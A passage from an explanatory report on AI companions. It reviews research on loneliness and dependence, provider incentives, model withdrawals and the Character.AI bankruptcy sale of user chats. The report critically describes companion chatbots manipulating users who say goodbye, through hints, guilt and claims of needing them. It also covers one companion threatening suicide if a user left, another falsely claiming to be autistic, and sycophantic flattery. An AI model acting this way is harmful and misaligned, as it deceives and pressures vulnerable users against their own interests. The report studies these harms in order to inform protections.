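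Sam did improve people's mood just after they texted, much as the human partners did. It also showed more empathy than the students, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes two possible reasons. One is that students expressed far more empathy to a human partner than to Sam, and caring for someone may be part of how people bond. The other is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of those paired with Sam kept talking to it.

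The human pairs had briefly met in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, so they had limited room to improve. Even so, the trial suggests that a chatbot can match a stranger for 15 minutes but not for two weeks because a stranger may become a friend, and nothing comparable happens with Sam.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

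The largest trial of loneliness and ordinary chatbot use is a four-week experiment with 981 people and over 300,000 messages, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

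The current abstract reports no significant effects of these assignments on any of the four outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

Random assignment lets researchers treat a difference between groups as an effect of what they assigned, but participants in this trial chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily task. Someone having a terrible month might have talked to it for an hour a night and ended the month lonelier than someone having a good month who stopped after five minutes. The trial's link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore no better evidence of cause than the same link in a survey.

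Some early accounts missed this limitation or drew conclusions that the trial couldn't support. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the trial along with a second study. Its headline suggested that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so any drop in loneliness over the four weeks might have been due to the season, or to the fact that people who feel unusually lonely at the start of a study often feel more typical by the end. The article did mention that the trial had no group without ChatGPT, but only after presenting the results.

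The trial gives fairly good evidence that a voice or a personal topic makes little average difference over a month of short daily conversations. It can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, so it also doesn't show the opposite, that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

### Whom people say they would turn to

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily five-minute conversations about personal issues over 28 days made people less inclined to seek support from humans and more inclined to seek it from AI. This result appears more worrying, but it comes from a further analysis of the same 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so it is not confirmation from a second trial.

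At the start and end, participants said which they would rather confide in about personal matters, a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

These figures are compatible with the main paper's lack of significant effects because preference was not one of its four main outcomes. They also deserve more weight than the link with heavy use because the researchers assigned the topics at random. Shi, Fang and colleagues don't report a formal test of the differences between topics, but the pattern is what one would expect if talking about personal matters caused the change.

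They explain it as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier than others. People who get a good response from an AI revise their view of what it can do and are more likely to go back to it. This often happens by accident. Someone who asks for help with a tense email to a colleague may end up venting about the colleague. The payroll clerk, who started with spreadsheet formulas, would have followed a similar path.

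But people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still talk to their friends as much as before. The same trial measured how much participants socialised and found no significant difference between those assigned personal topics and those assigned other topics. So the change in preference had not led to a detectable loss of human contact by the end of the month. A loss might appear later, or people might just have learned that a chatbot is a reasonable option for small problems late at night.

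### Character.AI users at one point in time

A month of companion use, or ten minutes a day, may be too little to change someone's social life. Researchers can't easily assign people to spend hours a day with a companion for a year, so the evidence on long, heavy use comes from people who chose it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 11.8% of them, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

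In the survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users who interacted with chatbots equally intensively (regression coefficient −0.48). This association was stronger among those who used chatbots more intensively or shared more personal information with them. Companionship use also did not appear to make up for having few friends, because the link between a small network and low well-being was about as strong among companionship users as among everyone else.

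Stanford University (2026) reported in its announcement of the study that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, and quoted Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The paper is more careful and presents two possibilities, that relying on companions lowers well-being and that people with low well-being seek companions and confide in them.

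The conversations make the second possibility plausible. When people disclosed a lot, 60.8% of conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were probably suffering before they used the chatbot, and some described troubles dating back to childhood. A one-time survey can't show whether talking to the chatbot eased or worsened their distress.

Such a survey could make a helpful companion look harmful. Suppose people who score 60 on a loneliness scale start using a companion and drop to 55, while people who score 30 don't use one. The survey would find that users were 25 points lonelier than non-users, even though the companion had made every user less lonely.

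### The same app a year later

The same group surveyed people twice to better test cause and effect. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,182 users of Character.AI answered a first survey, and 439 answered a second about a year later. The sample probably overlaps with the one in the earlier paper, so the two studies are probably not fully independent.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to do so a year later, and also to use them for companionship and confide in them. Their initial use did not directly predict their later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. But people who were still heavily engaged after a year had slightly lower well-being.

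The researchers' explanation is displacement, the crowding out of human contact by time with an AI. They tested it in two steps. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity). People who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about +0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

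−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

This effect is very small. If it were entirely causal, someone whose use became one standard deviation more intensive would fall from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th because of lost human contact. The figures for companionship and self-disclosure were also −0.02.

According to the abstract, lower in-person contact mainly explained the links between chatbot use and well-being, but the estimates don't really support this. For intensity of use, −0.02 of the link ran through in-person contact and −0.06 did not, although the −0.06 was not statistically significant. On these figures, in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total.

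The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had lost touch with friends for other reasons could have become unhappy and turned to Character.AI, and the data would look the same.

The two studies also had conflicting results on intensity of use. In the first, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being (+0.27), although the donated chat histories did not show this. In the second, sustained intensive use was associated with lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for different variables in each study, which may explain the change of sign, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

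### Do lonely people seek chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

At least four explanations could explain a link between companion use and loneliness. Each would lead to different results in studies that assign companions at random or follow the same people over time.

| Explanation | If researchers assign some people a companion | If researchers survey the same people repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
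| Lonely people seek companions | Loneliness does not rise | Loneliness rises first, then use |
| Companions displace people | Contact falls and loneliness rises | Use rises first, then loneliness |
| Both happen | Contact falls and loneliness rises | Each tends to follow the other |
| Something else, such as moving to a new city, causes both | Loneliness does not rise | Both rise after the event |

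Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) is the best attempt so far to use repeated surveys to separate the effect of AI companionship on loneliness from the reverse effect. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year, four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

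A simple model for data of this kind has two equations:

L(next) = usual L + *a* · L(now) + *b* · C(now)

C(next) = usual C + *c* · C(now) + *d* · L(now)

L is a person's loneliness and C is their companion use. A positive *b* means that more use tends to come before more loneliness, as displacement predicts, and a positive *d* means that more loneliness tends to come before more use. The "usual" terms account for lasting differences between people. Without them, someone who is always lonely and always uses companions could make it look as if one caused the other, even if neither ever changed.

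When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, they found influence in both directions. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that less connected people turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their connection.

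The evidence that lonely people seek chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Their measures disagree, perhaps because chatbot use affects the feeling of isolation before it affects relationships, or perhaps because the single question gave a chance result.

They also asked about events that might cause both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that a breakup tended to lead to less social connection but not to more chatbot use, and that major life events in general did not predict greater use. For the events they covered, this weakens the fourth explanation, though people can also have a bad few months without any event that a survey would record.

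The interval between surveys also affects what they can detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When someone's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other in surveys six or twelve months later. If companions affect people within days, researchers who survey them four months apart could miss the effect or mistake which change came first.

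Random assignment is the best way to test whether companions cause loneliness, because it prevents people's existing loneliness from influencing how much they use AI. No trial that assigned people to a chatbot has so far shown that it made them lonelier on average than a comparison group without one. This is evidence against a strong displacement effect from light use. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks was closer to everyday use, and they became slightly less lonely. But it covered AI assistants in general, so it doesn't show that companionship was responsible.

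A better trial would recruit people who already use companions heavily, ask a randomly chosen group of them to cut down for several months, and record how much time all the participants spend with other people. Researchers could also test whether loneliness drives companion use by giving some lonely users regular human contact, as the students in Li's trial had, and checking whether they open the app less than the others.

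### Who drops out, and what people can report

Many participants in the longer studies did not complete them. The follow-up of Character.AI users lost 63% of its participants, and only 979 of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's study answered all four surveys. This could bias the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

In the Character.AI study, people who returned for the follow-up had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. But the correction can't recover what happened to the people who left. Some may have withdrawn from everything, including surveys, while others may have made friends and stopped doing surveys for money. Either outcome would matter a great deal for judging how companion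 use affects loneliness and social life. At least some of the dropout was probably unrelated to chatbots, since 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site.

Of the 439 people who came back, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted these 108 people's use as zero, and got similar results when they excluded them.

Dropout can also distort short experiments. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, 23% of the chatbot group left, compared with 14% of the comparison group. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

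Almost all of these findings also rely on self-reports. Guingrich and Graziano's trial shows why this is a problem. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika were much more likely to think it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.61 to 0.71), but their scores on the separate questionnaire about social health were no different. They may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and assumed it was doing them good.

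A measure of use can have the same problem. The first Character.AI survey classed people as intensive users partly because they felt proud of using chatbots, so the measure captured some enthusiasm as well as time. Records of calls and meetings would be better evidence of displacement than people's estimates, though collecting them would invade people's privacy. The students' exchange of contact details is a rare example of a social outcome that researchers could observe directly.

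### Who might benefit

A companion's effect on someone's social life depends on what it replaces. If the clerk talks to her assistant when she would otherwise have watched television, she may lose little human contact. If she used to ring her sister after a bad day and now opens the app instead, both of them lose a conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that replacing human contact can also affect a user's friends and family, which researchers will miss if they survey only users.

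The case for companions is strongest for people who have no one to call. A fellow student is better company than a chatbot, but someone who is housebound, or awake at three in the morning, may not have that choice. For them, it is more relevant to compare the chatbot with doing nothing. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, people became lonelier when they did nothing and less lonely when they used the chatbot. Such relief may still be worthwhile even if it lasts only an evening.

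But it isn't clear that the loneliest people gain the most. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments scored below the middle of the loneliness scale on average, and most of the students in Li's trial were not very lonely. The Character.AI surveys include more people who seek companionship, but they can't show what those people would have been like without Character.AI. Someone who is severely isolated might get more comfort from an AI companion than the trials suggest, or find it harder to start looking for human company again.

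Companions may also suit some purposes better than others. A person could rehearse a difficult conversation with one before having it with a friend, or use one to get through a few weeks in a new city. A useful study of these cases would check whether the person later talked to the friend or had met anyone in the city after a few months, which a loneliness score taken just after a chat would not show.

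## How providers can exploit or break the bond

Anyone who depends on a companion also depends on what its provider wants and on whether the provider survives. Suppose the payroll clerk decides to spend fewer evenings with her assistant. When she types that she is off to ring her sister, it replies that it has just noticed something about her manager. She might well stay to find out what. The company behind the assistant chose or at least allowed that reply, and may earn money when people stay. The company can also change the assistant overnight, shut it down or sell it.

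### Where persuasion ends

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about what this covers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses conscious reasoning, usually because it is hidden. Others treat it as trickery that induces a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. A third group sees it as pressure that penalizes refusal without making it impossible.

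Each account of manipulation has trouble with some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, so manipulation isn't always hidden. A child who nags for a phone isn't tricking anyone, so it isn't always trickery either. But if every appeal to something other than reason counted as manipulation, a candidate who dressed up for a job interview would be manipulating the employer.

A companion app that tells a user it exists only for them and needs them to stay invites guilt about a loneliness it almost certainly doesn't feel. This is manipulation on the trickery account, and probably on the pressure account too. A friend who says "don't go yet, I've missed you" may be telling the truth, and the guest can consider that when deciding whether to leave. If the clerk's assistant reminded her that applications for the teaching course closed at midnight, it would also keep her in the app, but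 it would give her a reason she would want to have.

### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye before closing an app, which lets the software detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

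The researchers tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played a user for four exchanges, the researchers sent the goodbye, and two of them classified the reply. Of 200 replies from each app, they judged 59% manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The published average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it gives 31%. No real users took part in this test, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", and the simulated users had no history with the apps. The rates might be higher or lower for someone who has used a companion for a year.

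An experiment then tested whether these replies keep people talking. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye to a chatbot, which gave either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' tactics. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

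| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user or forbids leaving | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
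| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The abstract's claim that these tactics raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which averaged only 0.23 among people who got the neutral reply. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation 82 seconds longer. Losing that much time on one evening is minor, but nobody has tested the effect of a companion doing this every night for months.

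The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations where people had replied again, about three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Guilt had no detectable effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for a chatbot. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond.

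The last column suggests that competition won't remove the most effective tactic, hinting that there is something more to say. People said they would abandon an app if its replies were clingy or commanding, but the hint made them no more likely to quit than a neutral goodbye did, even though they rated it as more manipulative. A company that tested replies on its users and kept whatever raised usage without losing customers would probably end up using the hint.

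### Companions that resist a break-up

Evidence about longer relationships is less systematic. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with an AI. Most shared extracts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and others used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek.

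Their companions often pushed for more closeness, then made it hard to step back. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion sent a woman notifications while she was visiting her real boyfriend, asking why she was with him instead. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. In the worst case, a Character.AI companion told a woman it would kill itself if she left. She had already put up with its insults and its objections to her clothes, and the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

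Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns". These designs exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act to benefit the product instead of themselves. The term covers more than goodbyes. For example, one woman's companion would start arguments and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay to continue.

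The study can't show how common any of this is. Several participants had posted publicly about their relationships, which may make them unusual, and all participants chose which extracts to share. Some companions behaved well. When one woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, though it added that she would always have it. Some participants also valued the relationship, including an autistic man who thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. His companion had falsely claimed to be autistic too, so it may have both helped and deceived him.

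### Manipulation that nobody planned

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but they observed the companions' behaviour, not the companies' decisions. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the farewell tactics come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from side effects of other training. Human fiction and conversation include many clinging lovers, and a model trained on them may imitate that behaviour.

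Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and one approach is to look for it in the designer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that evidence about the designer or an app's stated purpose can reveal this intention, and that foreseeable harm could be enough, as in negligence. A test based on the designer's intention is harder to apply when a system has learned its behaviour from data.

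Another response is to define intention so that software can have it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) describes a test under which a system intends an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring it about, and gains from it. A companion trained to lengthen conversations might meet all four conditions when it hints at a secret as a user is leaving. A companion that only copies a jealous lover from a novel probably would not, because it gains nothing if the user stays.

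Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require intention. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* notes that a website's design can serve a function that nobody intended. On this "indifference" view, which Klenk (2024) also favours in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and is indifferent to whether it reveals good reasons to the person. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains that few philosophers take this view because too many kinds of influence may then count as manipulation.

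The indifference view seems the most useful for companions, because it lets an outsider judge a reply without access to the company's emails. Intention still matters for blame. A firm that knew its characters threatened suicide and kept the feature because it improved retention has done something worse than a firm that carelessly failed to notice. Since the audit of farewells came out in 2025, the companies it named have had little excuse for not checking what their characters say.

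### What providers earn from the bond

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising or a mix of these. Loyal users increase revenue from each source, but in different ways. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and every audited app except Flourish sold premium features.

Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, because it can show more ads. A limit on free messages gives it a reason to make them intense, as the woman with the quarrelsome boyfriend discovered. With a flat monthly subscription, the company mainly needs users not to cancel. It pays for the computing power each message uses, so a subscriber who chats briefly and stays for years may be more profitable than one who talks all night. The company therefore has less reason to prolong each conversation, but more reason to make it painful to leave for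 good. Heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. Character.AI's users were very attached to it, yet its income did not cover its costs, according to a December 2026 Futurism article by Dupré.

General assistants have similar incentives. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a Center for Democracy & Technology study that covers ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Replika. The study finds that chatbots can lead people to keep paying, chatting and giving up data. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised to label them, keep them out of the answers and not sell conversations to advertisers. If it keeps these promises, ChatGPT won't behave like the holiday assistant, which favours hotels that have paid for access. But OpenAI would still earn more when people spent longer in the app,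 and users can't easily check whether this affects how it trains the model to talk to them.

A provider's incentives can also push a system toward manipulation without any rule telling it to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system scored on people's behaviour will often score higher by changing that behaviour, and that it has more opportunities to do so when it is optimised over a longer period. The argument from shared goals does not rule this out.

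### Whether personal details make an AI more persuasive

A year of the clerk's conversations would show an assistant which of her worries to exploit. Klenk imagines a health assistant that tells someone they should be ashamed of a meal they ordered, which it could single out only because it had access to their recent purchases.

Experiments disagree about how much such knowledge adds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did not do significantly better than a human. The 81% figure overstates what the personal details alone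 contributed, because it compares personalised GPT-4 with human debaters rather than with unpersonalised GPT-4.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and more than 700 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with facts and evidence, increased it much more. Those methods also tended to make the model's claims less accurate, which should worry users more than personalisation does.

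The larger study is better evidence about politics, but a few facts about a stranger are much less than what someone confides over a year, and people may hold political views more firmly than views about which course to take. In the Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, people accepted somewhat more of a chatbot's plausible suggestions when it remembered earlier sessions, though that result was exploratory. The effect is probably small for most single messages and uncertain for long relationships.

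A small effect can still be valuable to an advertiser. If an assistant recommended a product to ten million people and used their personal details to persuade one more in every hundred to buy it, the advertiser would gain 100,000 sales. Each user would have little reason to notice or complain.

### When the companion changes

A provider can break the bond by changing the product, even if it doesn't want to exploit anyone. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection.

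OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder. People protested online, some with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

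De Freitas and colleagues studied both episodes in a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, summarised in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). They classified 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
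| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Many people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. The mental health posts used terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", but this doesn't mean the users had been diagnosed with a disorder. The percentages count posts rather than users, and people unhappy with an update are more likely to post about it than contented ones, so the share of all users who grieved was probably much smaller.

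The rise was larger for Replika, which people use mainly for intimate relationships. Replika's change was also abrupt, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Both companies had defensible reasons for what they did. Italy's regulator was worried about children, and later fined Replika's parent company €5 million. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, as much of the research on flattery recommends. Making an assistant more honest can therefore hurt people who had grown attached to the flattering version. De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is itself a problem, since it can give people security and support, but it leaves them exposed to decisions they have no say in.

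### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A provider can also run out of money. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier that year it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. In 2025 it had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but it still held their old chats.

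Users' chats were among the assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to the attorneys general, the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Many users had treated the characters as friends, therapists or lovers, and some characters had encouraged them to confide. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist that promised testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

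The dispute began within weeks. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court for a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia made the same request. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states had also proposed nine conditions on the handling of user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of them appear in the company's 48-page sale form.

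In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to open the bidding for the app and its user data at $10 million. The bidder's backer had set it up only the day before, and Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that this first deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

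By then, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of user data on those terms. They argued that Character.AI had promised its users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Maryland's attorney general asked the court to change the terms of the auction (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

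Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It would get the brand, the apps, the AI models and the user data. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The cash in the winning bid comes to about $1.30 for each adult American account, and that price also covers the brand, apps and models.

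Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the sale is to a data buyer. It says the new owner would keep the service running, and the data would move with it so that users could still reach their characters and chat histories. The company also says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed court approval. The court had moved its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.

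Excluding minors improves on the initial deal, but the company has to know which users are minors, and it might miss a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. The buyer also gets the models, which retain whatever they learned from an account even if that account is excluded from the sale. Jones argues that the court should first establish whether the company built the models with data it had no right to use.

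For adults, keeping a companion can conflict with keeping what they told it private. Many would lose a companion they had talked to for years if their data stayed behind, but if it moves, a company they never chose will hold everything they told that companion. The clerk would face the same choice if her assistant's maker failed. Character.AI's users have had to rely on state officials to argue this issue on their behalf.

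### What might protect users

If users held their own data, a bankrupt company would have no chats to sell. Branwen proposes this with guardian angels on private servers, and a simpler version would keep the history on the user's phone. The provider's model would still write the replies, though, so it could hint at secrets to keep the user from leaving when they said goodbye. Users might also lose the companion if they lost their phone.

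Portability, the right to take one's history and stored memories to another provider, would make it easier to leave a company that behaved badly. It would probably do less to ease users' grief when a model changes. People called the updated ChatGPT "someone else" even though they were using the same account, which suggests that much of what they missed was the model's manner. Users can't take that to a competitor unless the company releases the model. Volunteers could then keep GPT-4o running indefinitely, but it would still flatter users, and no one would be responsible for fixing it.

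Providers could more easily give users notice before a major change, so that they have time to save conversations, try the replacement or arrange other support. Nobody has tested whether notice reduces distress, and the smaller reaction to GPT-5 is weak evidence that it does. Notice also conflicts with safety when a feature is dangerous. A company that finds its characters threatening suicide should not leave them running for a month. A sensible rule might require notice before a company changes an assistant's personality or withdraws a model, unless the risk is urgent.

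A duty of loyalty goes furthest, requiring a provider to put users' interests ahead of its own when the two conflict, somewhat as a trustee must. It would cover manipulative attempts to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, hidden commissions and careless sales of data, and it would legally require the goodwill that many users already assume. The main objection is that someone has to decide what a user's interests are, and a firm with a duty to protect users from bad decisions might start making their decisions for them. The duty would also have to bind whoever bought the company. This could conflict with a bankruptcy court's aim of raising money for creditors, because a buyer will usually pay less for data it can hardly use.

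Lawmakers could avoid part of that objection by starting with narrow duties. Chen and Hiniker's first recommendation, that companions let people end the relationship, doesn't require lawmakers to decide what a good life is. It is also fairly easy to check, because a regulator could send each app 200 goodbyes and count the replies that try to stop the user from leaving. Flourish's score of zero shows that an app can meet this standard, although Flourish had less financial incentive to keep users from leaving because it carried no advertisements and sold no premium features.

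## Where reliance becomes unhealthy dependence

An app that let people leave freely could still have users who couldn't do without it. Many of them might be fine, since people also depend on glasses and spouses. Dependence is unhealthy when it causes harm or displaces other parts of a person's life, but parents and regulators also need to know what signs to look for.

At least seven signs are in use or have been proposed, and they often disagree. Three invented cases help to compare them.

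- A man whose muscle disease keeps him at home most days talks to a companion for two hours daily. It helps him plan outings and rehearse awkward phone calls, and he now sees friends every week instead of every month.
- The payroll clerk, another year on, clears every decision with her assistant, from the wording of an email to whether to accept a lunch invitation. Her work is as good as ever.
- A boy of 15 talks to a chatbot character until four in the morning, deletes the chats and tells his parents he was asleep. He has started to nod off at school.

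### Hours, distress and craving

The amount of use is the easiest sign to measure. It identifies the boy as dependent, but it also wrongly identifies the disabled man and may miss the clerk, whose questions take a few seconds each. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. The time of day may be more informative than the total, because hours spent chatting at night usually replace sleep.

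Distress at losing the AI shows that it matters to someone, but not that their dependence is unhealthy. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a feeling of "incompleteness" in people who can't reach their AI. A wheelchair user whose chair breaks is also distressed, and the remedy is to fix the chair. The disabled man might be very upset if his companion disappeared, partly because he has fewer ways to replace it. The clerk might show no distress as long as her assistant never goes offline.

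Wanting without liking is closer to what people usually mean by compulsion. In the month-long British trial, almost a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. This sign would identify someone who opens an app every night and wonders why. But it would wrongly flag people who want something for reasons other than pleasure, as most physiotherapy patients do, and it would miss the boy if he enjoys all the time he spends with the AI.

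### Lost company and a damaged life

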